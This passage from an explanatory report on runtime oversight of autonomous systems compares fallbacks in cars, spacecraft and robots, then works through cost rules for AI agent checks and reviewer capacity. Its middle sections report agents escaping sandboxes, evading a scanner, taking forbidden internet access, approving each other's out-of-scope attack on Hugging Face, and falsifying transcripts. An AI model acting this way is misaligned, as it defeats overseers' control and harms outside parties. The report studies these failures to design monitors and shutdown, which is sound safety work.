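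An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed how that judgement can fail. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is normally safer than blocking traffic, and dragged her about 20 feet. An engineering review found that the car had mistaken the impact for a side collision. Cruise later changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was.

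Remote staff can also be overwhelmed by requests, as happened during a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars sent so many requests that staff fell behind, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Although staff were on duty, the effect on the waiting cars was much the same as if nobody had been available.

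Both cases became known because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. They do show that a fallback needs testing in unusual conditions, especially ones that affect many vehicles at once. A company that sizes its remote staff for an average day will have too few people when many cars need help at the same time.

### Spacecraft beyond the reach of quick help

A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so engineers on Earth can't respond in time to a sudden fault there. Spacecraft therefore carry fault protection, software that detects a problem, isolates the failed part and puts the craft into a safe mode. In safe mode, the craft shuts down anything it doesn't need, keeps itself powered and waits for instructions.

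On 4 July 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons probe was due to pass Pluto, its main computer became overloaded. The probe switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode and contacted Earth. Signals took about four and a half hours each way, so each exchange with engineers took about nine hours. The engineers restored normal operation by 7 July, and the flyby went ahead on schedule.

Safe mode worked because the probe had three days to spare. During the flyby, waiting nine hours for help would have meant missing the planet, so engineers changed the fault protection for that period to have the probe try to fix a problem and return to its schedule. The right fallback for the same machine changed within a week, and the engineers could prepare for this because they knew exactly when the flyby would happen.

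### Robots in places with people

Hospital and household robots seldom have such a precise schedule. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose a fixed sequence for a robot that meets a situation it can't handle. The robot first secures anything it is holding, then announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the person responsible and waits. The order makes sense because a robot that froze while holding a tray of hot food might drop it. The last two steps still rely on someone eventually coming.

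If a robot's record falls below the required standard, their scheme also lowers its level of autonomy without waiting for anyone to decide. The scheme offers no way to approve robots that work without any supervision or limits, because Eide and Holt think the evidence doesn't yet support approving them.

Eide and Holt propose that before a robot works with some independence in a care institution, it should complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. That allows one intervention in the minimum period. A robot that passed with one intervention in 400 hours could still have a true rate of about 1.2 per 100 hours, the upper 95 percent confidence bound, which is nearly five times the limit. The paper is an unreviewed preprint from the company that developed the approval scheme.

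In simulations by Qin and colleagues, the monitor detected 61.3 percent of violations during a task. The five alternatives they compared it with had no such monitoring and detected none. The simulations also tested automatic recovery, which succeeded in 90.7 percent of cases. Detection seems to be the weaker part, since even a good fallback is of little use when nothing triggers it.

### A model that kept trying

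Software agents can usually stop without hurting anyone, but those that run for hours or days have more opportunities to do something nobody wanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they ran into a restriction, while this one often looked for a way around it.

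In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them on a public site. In another, it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted, and got past a scanner that had blocked its first attempt. OpenAI could identify the problems and pause access because only a limited group was using the model, under monitoring.

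OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rely on checking actions one at a time. Before restoring limited access, it added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. If the user is asleep, the session stays paused, which delays the work without making it less safe.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI published no rates. It judged all the misses to be low in severity. One was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end, but it timed out before it ran. The low rating appears to reflect what happened more than what the model attempted.

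OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, credited OpenAI for taking the model down but warned that a developer who keeps patching one problem after another is "sitting on a time bomb". Tests built from past failures are a weak guide to new ones. On the day OpenAI published its account, its staff found evidence that its agents had attacked another company.

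### Hundreds of agents and a late alarm

The other company was Hugging Face. OpenAI had been running difficult cybersecurity tests with some safeguards switched off to measure what its models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

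The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Wijk and colleagues.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an earlier message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert reaches on-call staff, who advise that the test doesn't need to stop |
| 8 July | Agents start the main message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
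| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |

Within hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. Traffic averaged about ten messages a minute, day and night, over the whole period, which was too many for any reviewer to approve each one carefully.

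The agents' speed doesn't fully explain the outcome, however. They needed more than two days to get from the first message to the break-in, and OpenAI's next decisive alert came six days after the attack ended. People had also been available on 27 June and had let the test continue. An earlier alarm, or a stricter rule for responding to one, might have been enough.

The incident is also weak evidence that a governance layer fails against autonomous agents, because much of the layer was missing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company was running neither its monitors of agents' reasoning nor its automatic reviewer of actions on these tests. Preliminary experiments afterwards suggest that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI examined.

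OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have given a person plenty of time to respond. But OpenAI had improved its monitors with the incident in mind, so they would probably take longer to detect something unfamiliar.

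### When agents approve each other

One agent hesitated during the attack because Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent responded by posting a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. It had no authority to approve anything, but the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. A layer that runs without people should accept approvals only from a source whose identity and authority it can verify, and should treat messages from other agents as ordinary data.

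Auto mode addresses a related problem when one agent delegates work to another. To the second agent, the instruction looks like a request from the user, so a check on that agent alone might accept something the user never asked for. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over. It also reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back, in case hidden instructions hijacked that agent. At that stage it only adds a warning, since the actions have already happened.

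Agents may also interfere with the records that monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified parts in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, though the exact share is uncertain because they had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors receive. The finding by Wijk and colleagues is still a good reason to keep the layer's own log where agents can't write to it.

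### Stopping without waiting for a person

Since the incident, OpenAI staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, a test could keep running while staff were unsure. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds, and eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

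OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks jobs across the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a monitoring model can order the stop itself. The software that runs a model must request permission from Control Room before the model produces output. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because permissions are stored for a short time.

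An incident in September shows how much time human review can add. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Under the new rule, that person could have spent most of another half hour deciding. If the monitor had triggered the stop when it raised the alert, output would have ended about 35 seconds later.

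Even 35 seconds is slow for a large group of agents. If 700 agents each took a step every 3.75 seconds, the pace in Chen and colleagues' tests, they would take about 6,500 steps in that time. A shutdown of this kind is an asynchronous check, so preventing the first harmful action still requires a synchronous check or a limit on what the agents can reach.

If Control Room fails, it blocks the models' output until it recovers. OpenAI can accept this because it can pause the research, and a false alarm wastes some computing time. The same design would be dangerous in a car on a motorway. If the car loses contact with a central server, it should bring itself to a controlled stop.

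### Where autonomy favours a layer and where it defeats one

The case for a runtime governance layer is stronger when no person is available, provided that a few measurements can reveal the danger and the system can reach a safe state in time. An insulin pump is a good example, because a sensor can detect low blood sugar, the pump can pause delivery, and waiting for a clinician could be fatal. The safe state also has to last until somebody can help. An overnight coding job can stay paused indefinitely and a space probe can stay in safe mode for days or longer, but a patient can safely go without insulin for only hours.

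The sceptics' argument is strongest if most of the uncertain cases need context that the layer doesn't have, and refusing is about as harmful as allowing. Suppose an agent manages hospital beds overnight and has one free intensive care bed for two patients. A layer can check that the bed is free and that both records are complete, but it can't use a preset answer to decide which patient should have it. A stricter rule doesn't solve the problem because the hospital still has to give someone the bed, so it needs a doctor on call more than another automatic check.

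Both conditions can apply within one system. Mavračić's military example is a layer that prevents an autonomous strike across a jurisdictional boundary. A fixed rule can compare a target's coordinates with a map in far less than a second, and holding fire is usually safe for an attacking weapon. But the same layer may be unable to tell reliably whether a vehicle inside the permitted area is carrying soldiers or a family. Holding fire is also not a safe fallback for a weapon that defends a ship against missiles, because the crew may die.

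Mavračić also wants the rules to be "inside the deployed agent itself". Keeping them on the same device makes sense if the connection might fail or the answer has to come quickly. But an agent that applies its own rules may ignore them when it goes wrong. In Simplex, the simple controller can share an aircraft with the complex one because the complex one cannot overrule it.

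## How to weigh the cost of a check against the harm it prevents

Comparing costs is useful only if a check can work. A company can settle four other questions first, because any one answer may be enough to decide the matter regardless of cost.

1. Does the law require a check? American brokers must check every order before it reaches an exchange, so they can choose only how to do it.
2. Is there a point where the layer can stop the action? If a recruitment agent runs entirely on a vendor's servers, the employer has to restrict the agent's access or check the finished list.
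3. Do even the slowest checks finish before the deadline? If not, the company can try a faster check, judge the plan in advance or limit what the system can do.
4. Is there a safe fallback if the check refuses, crashes or runs out of time? If not, engineers have to build one before they add the check.
5. Does the check prevent more harm than it costs?

The cost comparison comes last because a large enough potential loss makes almost any check look worthwhile. The risk of a robot arm injuring someone would easily justify the cost of a model judge, but the judge would be too slow to stop the arm.

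### The cost rule

A synchronous check on one kind of action pays for itself if

p × r × u × H > D + F + C

The left side is the average loss the check prevents per action of that kind, where p is the chance that an action is harmful, r is the share of harmful actions the check stops, H is the loss from a harmful action, and u is the share of that loss nobody can undo. The right side is the loss the check causes per action: D from delay, F from wrongful blocks, and C from running the check.

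The rule includes u because a company can often repair harm it didn't prevent. Suppose staff notice 90 percent of an agent's mistakes in time and recover 90 percent of the loss from each. They recover 81 percent of the total, so u, the unrecovered share, is about 0.2. It is close to 1 for a bank transfer to a thief and close to 0 for an account credit, where an asynchronous check would usually be enough.

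### A coding agent

In this invented example, each of a coding agent's commands has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, a harmful command causes $5,000 of damage, and the share of that damage the company can't recover, u, is 0.2. Without a check, the company's unrecoverable losses average $1 per command.

Auto mode's classifier stopped 83 percent of overeager actions in Anthropic's tests, so it would prevent 83 cents of that dollar of expected harm. Suppose each check delays a programmer who earns $60 an hour by one second, which costs 1.7 cents, and uses one cent of computing. The classifier also wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless commands, which adds an average of 0.4 cents per check if each block wastes a minute. The total is about 3 cents, so the classifier would prevent more than 25 times as much harm as it costs.

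The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. A reviewer who stopped the same share would prevent about $0.14 of harm per command, but 20 seconds of review at $60 an hour costs $0.33. Reviewing every command would cost more than it saved, even if the reviewer never refused a safe one.

The two catch rates come from different sets of commands. On the set that the people reviewed, the classifier caught 89 percent, which would widen the gap.

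The answer depends on the stakes. In the next table, u is still 0.2, and the costs are still $0.03 for the classifier and $0.33 for the person.

| Chance of harm (p) | Loss (H) | Classifier prevents | Person prevents | What pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 | $0.017 | $0.003 | Neither |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $0.83 | $0.14 | Classifier |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $8.30 | $1.36 | Either one alone |
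| 1 in 100,000 | $5,000 | $0.008 | $0.001 | Neither |
| 1 in 100 | $5,000 | $8.30 | $1.36 | Either one alone |

Even if either check is worth its cost alone, the company shouldn't necessarily use both. Once the classifier is running, a human reviewer helps only by catching harmful commands that the classifier missed. In Anthropic's experiment, that was six of 1,053. At that rate, with p at 1 in 1,000, reviewing everything the classifier allowed would be worth the cost only if the loss were above about $290,000.

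Human review looks better for irreversible commands, where u is 1. The company then stands to lose $5 per command, and a reviewer has to catch an extra 7 percent of harmful commands to cover the cost of the review. The classifier missed 11 percent in the experiment, so the reviewer would need to catch about three in five of those. The testers caught one in 19, though an engineer who knows the system might come closer.

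The classifier can also cost more than the harm it prevents. On the deliberately ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues tested, it stopped only about 30 percent of the harmful actions it checked and wrongly blocked 32 percent of the others. With the same invented costs, it would prevent $0.30 of harm per command and cost $0.35. But harm is probably more common when requests are ambiguous, and if 1 in 100 commands were harmful, the classifier would again be well worth its cost.

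### Chow's rule and the decision to ask

The cost rule applies to a whole category of actions. To decide whether to escalate a single action, a company can start from Chow's result on when a classifier should leave a case undecided, published in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and declining to answer carries a loss of c, the classifier should decline whenever its best answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so a system choosing between two labels answers only if it is more than 80 percent sure of one. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a later form of the rule in which c can vary from case to case. That suits agents, since asking a person is more disruptive at 3 a.m. than at noon.

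Chow's rule treats all wrong answers as equally bad, but allowing a harmful command usually costs far more than blocking a harmless one. Let q be the chance that this particular command is harmful, L the loss nobody could undo, B the cost of a wrongful block and k the cost of asking. Allowing the command then has an expected cost of qL, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − q)B. Asking is cheapest if

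k/L < q < 1 − k/B

For the coding agent, L is $1,000, B is $1 and k is $0.33, so the layer should ask about any command whose chance of harm is between about 1 in 3,000 and 2 in 3. An average command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, which falls within that range, although under the cost rule, human review of such commands costs more than it saves.

The results differ because this version assumes the reviewer always decides correctly. If the reviewer stops only a share r of harmful commands, asking is better than allowing the command only when q exceeds k/(rL). With r at 0.136, this threshold is about 1 in 400, so the layer should ask only about commands at least two and a half times as risky as average.

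The rule is also hard to apply exactly. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that it is optimal only if the probabilities are known precisely, which is impossible in practice. But the layer only has to put each command on the correct side of the threshold. The probability is clearly below 1 in 400 for running a code formatter and clearly above it for deleting a database on a vague instruction. Commands near the threshold are harder to place, but a wrong choice there matters least on average.

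### Mistakes that spread

Both rules treat actions as separate, but an agent may base later steps on an early mistake, such as an invented inventory figure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of a review and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action. A number β measures how much the harm grows as errors pass through other unreviewed actions. The average cost per action is then

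(1 − a)c + a·h(1 + βa)

If errors don't spread, β is zero and the cheapest policy is all or nothing: review everything if h is greater than c, and otherwise nothing. If they do spread, the cheapest policy may be in between, at

a = (c − h) / (2βh)

For an agent whose expected harm is a third of the cost of review, the book's example leaves 78 percent of actions unreviewed, which corresponds to a β of about 1.3. Reviewing the other 22 percent is worthwhile, although no single review would be worthwhile if the error rate stayed the same.

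The formula assumes that reviewers catch every mistake. It also gives only the number of actions to review, not which ones. If later steps depend heavily on a few early ones, reviewing those early steps would probably prevent more harm than reviewing a random fifth of all actions.

### Rare catastrophes

The cost rule can lead to bad decisions about disasters that almost never happen. Suppose an action has a one in a billion chance of causing a $20 million loss that would close the company. A classifier that stops 83 percent of such actions prevents an average of less than two cents of loss per action and costs three cents, so under the rule the company would go without it. But if the company's agents take 10 million actions a year, the company would then have a 1 percent chance of closing each year.

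An average counts one loss of $20 million the same as 4,000 losses of $5,000, even though the company could survive the smaller losses. Nobody could measure a one-in-a-billion chance of the large loss. If 10,000 actions have caused no disaster, the true chance could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, the classifier would be worth about $5,000 per action. The same records are also consistent with a chance of one in a billion, at which it would be worth far less.

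*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns agents that rely on stored information, proposes limiting severe harm separately from expected loss. The agent may act only if the expected loss is no greater than a set limit or the cost of holding back. The chance of a loss above the set limit must also be no more than ε, a small probability the operator chooses, so an action can be ruled out even if its expected loss is acceptable.

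This is better than using the average alone, but the company still has to estimate the chance of a severe loss. If it can't, it should reduce H instead, which limits the damage whatever p is. For example, it could keep backups the agent has no permission to delete.

### Losses that fall on other people

A company may also leave out losses it doesn't pay for. If an agent sends 1,000 customers' records to a stranger, the company might spend $5,000 on notifying them while the customers lose $200 each. H is then $5,000 in the company's accounts and $205,000 in total. Counting the customers' losses may make a check that looked too expensive well worth having.

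Wrongful blocks have the same problem. Aldridge and Krawciw observe that banks rarely price a wrongly declined payment as carefully as fraud. A fraud loss appears directly on a loss statement, while the cost of a lost customer is diffuse and delayed. If a missed fraud costs M and a wrongful decline costs W, declining a payment is cheaper than approving it when the chance of fraud is above

W / (W + M)

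Suppose, with invented costs, that a bank is screening $400 payments for fraud. If it assumes a wrongful decline costs $10, it should decline any payment with more than a 2.4 percent chance of fraud. If the true cost, including the cost to the customer, is $100, the threshold should be 20 percent. The bank would then be declining payments with a fraud risk between 2.4 and 20 percent that it should approve, and at least four in five of those payments are honest.

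Aldridge and Krawciw want a team separate from the model's developers to approve both costs before deployment and whenever the bank retrains the model. They would also test whether wrongful declines fall more heavily on groups linked to a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, because an average value of F would hide that disparity.

### Eight deployments

The table applies the five questions to typical cases. A particular deployment may need something different, for example if a chatbot can also change bookings.

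| Deployment | What mostly decides the answer | Suitable check or alternative | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-information chatbot | Small losses and no actions to stop | Answers limited to published pages, with later review of a sample | Link to the page |
| Voice assistant | Pauses of about 200 ms | Fast classifier on speech, fixed rules on tool calls | Transfer the caller to a person |
| Coding agent | Stakes vary by command | Classifier, with a person for changes to live systems | Refuse and let the agent try another way |
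| Payments agent | Legal duties and irreversible transfers | Spending caps and a fraud classifier, with a person above a set sum | Hold the payment |
| Clinical coordinator | Serious harm, but time to check | Fixed rules on every change, with a clinician's signature for high-risk orders | Keep the action as a draft |
| Electronic trading | Legal duty and microsecond deadlines | Fixed limits on price, size and total exposure | Reject the order and halt the program |
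| Robot near people | A command every 20 ms | Fixed limits on each command, model judge on the plan | Move to a safe position |
| Unattended research agent | Nobody to ask | Sandbox and narrow credentials, with a classifier for actions outside the sandbox | Save the work and pause |

For the voice assistant, the robot and the trading program, the deadline rules out most checks before costs come into it.

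The chatbot is the weakest case for a synchronous check, but its mistakes can still be expensive. Aldridge and Krawciw discuss a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told a customer. An operator can reduce this risk by having the chatbot quote the published refund policy instead of paraphrasing it.

For the payments agent, the cost rule can help set the payment amount at which human review should begin. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and nobody can recover the money, a $0.33 review by someone who catches 13.6 percent of frauds pays for itself on payments above about $2,450. If the reviewer catches half, that threshold drops to about $670. Both thresholds would be higher if a fraud classifier had already removed the obvious cases.

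The clinical coordinator's fallback comes from the design by Wu and colleagues. High-risk orders stay as drafts until an authorised clinician signs them, so if no clinician is available, treatment is delayed but no unchecked order goes through. For urgent orders, the hospital needs another clinician who can sign.

Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes how three of Anthropic's customers divide approvals between auto mode and people. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, uses auto mode for most tasks but checks every tool call himself when a session can change live infrastructure. He applies the cost rule without numbers, weighing the time saved against "how catastrophic that would be" if the agent made a mistake. At Garner Health, an engineering manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

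Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight. One worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests for engineers to review in the morning. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands in their settings, and they choose tasks with a measurable score so the agent can tell whether it is making progress. Nuro is one of the customers Anthropic selected to promote its product, so its experience shows what is possible more than what is typical. An agent can also cheat to improve its score, as when OpenAI's model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. The agent's credentials should therefore give it no access to the answers or the scoring software.

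### Measuring before enforcing

A company starting out usually doesn't know p, r or F. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend introducing a layer in four steps. In observation, the company records actions in a standard form without blocking any. In shadow operation, the layer also produces decisions but doesn't enforce them, and reviewers look at where they differ from existing practice. In selective enforcement, the layer applies narrow allow and deny rules to kinds of action the company understands well, and sends ambiguous kinds to people. In broad enforcement, it covers more actions once the company understands the changed decisions, the reviewers' workload and how to handle incidents.

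This advice comes from the designers of one layer, who didn't compare it with other ways of introducing a layer. A layer that only observes also can't prevent harm, so the company should keep its existing controls, such as manual approval for live systems, until the new ones replace them.

In shadow operation, the company can measure wrongful blocks more easily than misses. The earlier example of 10,000 actions produced about 40 wrongful blocks but contained only ten harmful actions. To measure a catch rate of about 83 percent to within ten points, the company would need about 54 harmful actions, or 54,000 actions in all. Someone would also have to check the actions the layer would have allowed for harm. Planting realistic harmful actions in a test copy of the system is quicker, but the result depends on how well they resemble real mistakes.

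A governance layer can hold up many harmless cases. In the test based on EU and Austrian rules, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' layer would have sent 30 cases to a person that both human judges would have allowed. They report this as 20 percent of all 150 cases, but only 80 cases were harmless, so the layer would have held up 37.5 percent of those. A company would want to know this rate before putting the layer into use.

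Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as harmful. The two judges in that test agreed on all 150 cases, but each case came with its facts and the relevant legal sources. *DelegationBench* (2026) had three computer science students separately label whether an agent should act, ask or refuse in 156 scenarios. On the simpler question of whether the agent should act, their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two or three people label the same sample, the company can calculate r and F from each person's labels and see whether the cost rule gives the same answer for each.

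### What shadow records leave out

A company could try to predict the effect of a new check by replaying its logs. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, worked out when this is valid. In an example like theirs, a monitor gives an agent's four steps risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A check that ends the task at any score above 0.94 would stop the agent at the third step, and the log records everything up to that point.

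If the log records only that the task caused harm, nobody can tell whether the check would have prevented it. A check that stops a task at the third step would prevent harm at the fourth step but not at the second. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, leaving out the timing raised the upper bound on harm by up to two and a half times. A log should therefore record when harm occurred, as well as each proposed action and its score.

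Most coding tools let the agent try again after a refusal, but a shadow log can't show what the agent would do next. In the same tests, 7,200 recorded tasks weren't enough to decide whether to adopt either of two checks of this kind. Zhao and colleagues then saved the state of the test environment at each point where a check would have refused, and reran the agent from there. This led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent.

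The method assumes that nothing changes except the check. When the agent was told about the check in its prompt, the predictions no longer matched the live runs. The paper also recommends collecting logs under the most permissive check that is safe, because a company can replay a stricter check on those logs but can't see what a looser one would have allowed.

### How much people can review

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that reviewer capacity is part of the control system. If a layer sends people too many low-risk cases, teams may bypass it or approve requests mechanically. They suggest tracking unnecessary reviews, waiting times, cases per reviewer and the most common reasons for escalation.

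Reviewing 10,000 actions a day at 20 seconds each would take almost 56 hours of work. If only the irreversible actions needed review, and they made up 0.8 percent of the total as in Anthropic's sample, it would take about 27 minutes.

Too many escalations can make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20 percent. In a set of 125 difficult actions, with a capacity of 25 reviews, 57 percent of the dangerous actions got through when the layer escalated everything, compared with 42 percent when it escalated 64 percent of the actions.

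An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, if the layer escalated most routine work, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40 percent of the time. If it escalated about a quarter of routine work, the attack didn't succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

Turan assumed the pattern of fatigue instead of measuring it, so the percentages don't apply to real reviewers. A decline in catch rate is plausible, since Anthropic's testers also caught less as their sessions went on. In the cost rule, r therefore falls as the number of reviews rises, so a company can't use a catch rate measured on ten requests a day to justify sending 500 a day.

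The calculation should also include the time spent waiting for a reviewer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) separates the costs of submitting a question, answering it and waiting for the answer. If a reviewer takes ten minutes on average to reach a request, and each minute of delay costs five cents, the wait adds $0.50 to the $0.33 cost of the reviewer's time. A search can't replace permission, but an agent that needs only a fact may do better to search first, as long as the search costs less than its chance of success multiplied by the cost of asking and waiting.

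*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and level of risk. If reviewers get more requests than they can handle, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add staff.

A company whose agents keep getting busier will need to revisit its thresholds. In *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the backlog of review work follows

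Q′ = max(0, Q + A − K)

where Q is the present backlog, A the work that arrives in a period, K the work reviewers can do in that time and Q′ the backlog afterwards. If demand grows steadily and K doesn't, the share that people review has to fall towards zero, or the backlog will grow without limit. With the same staff and twice as many actions each year, the company must halve that share every year. It should first stop sending people the actions where a review prevents the least loss, and then move those to an automatic check or remove the agent's power to take them.
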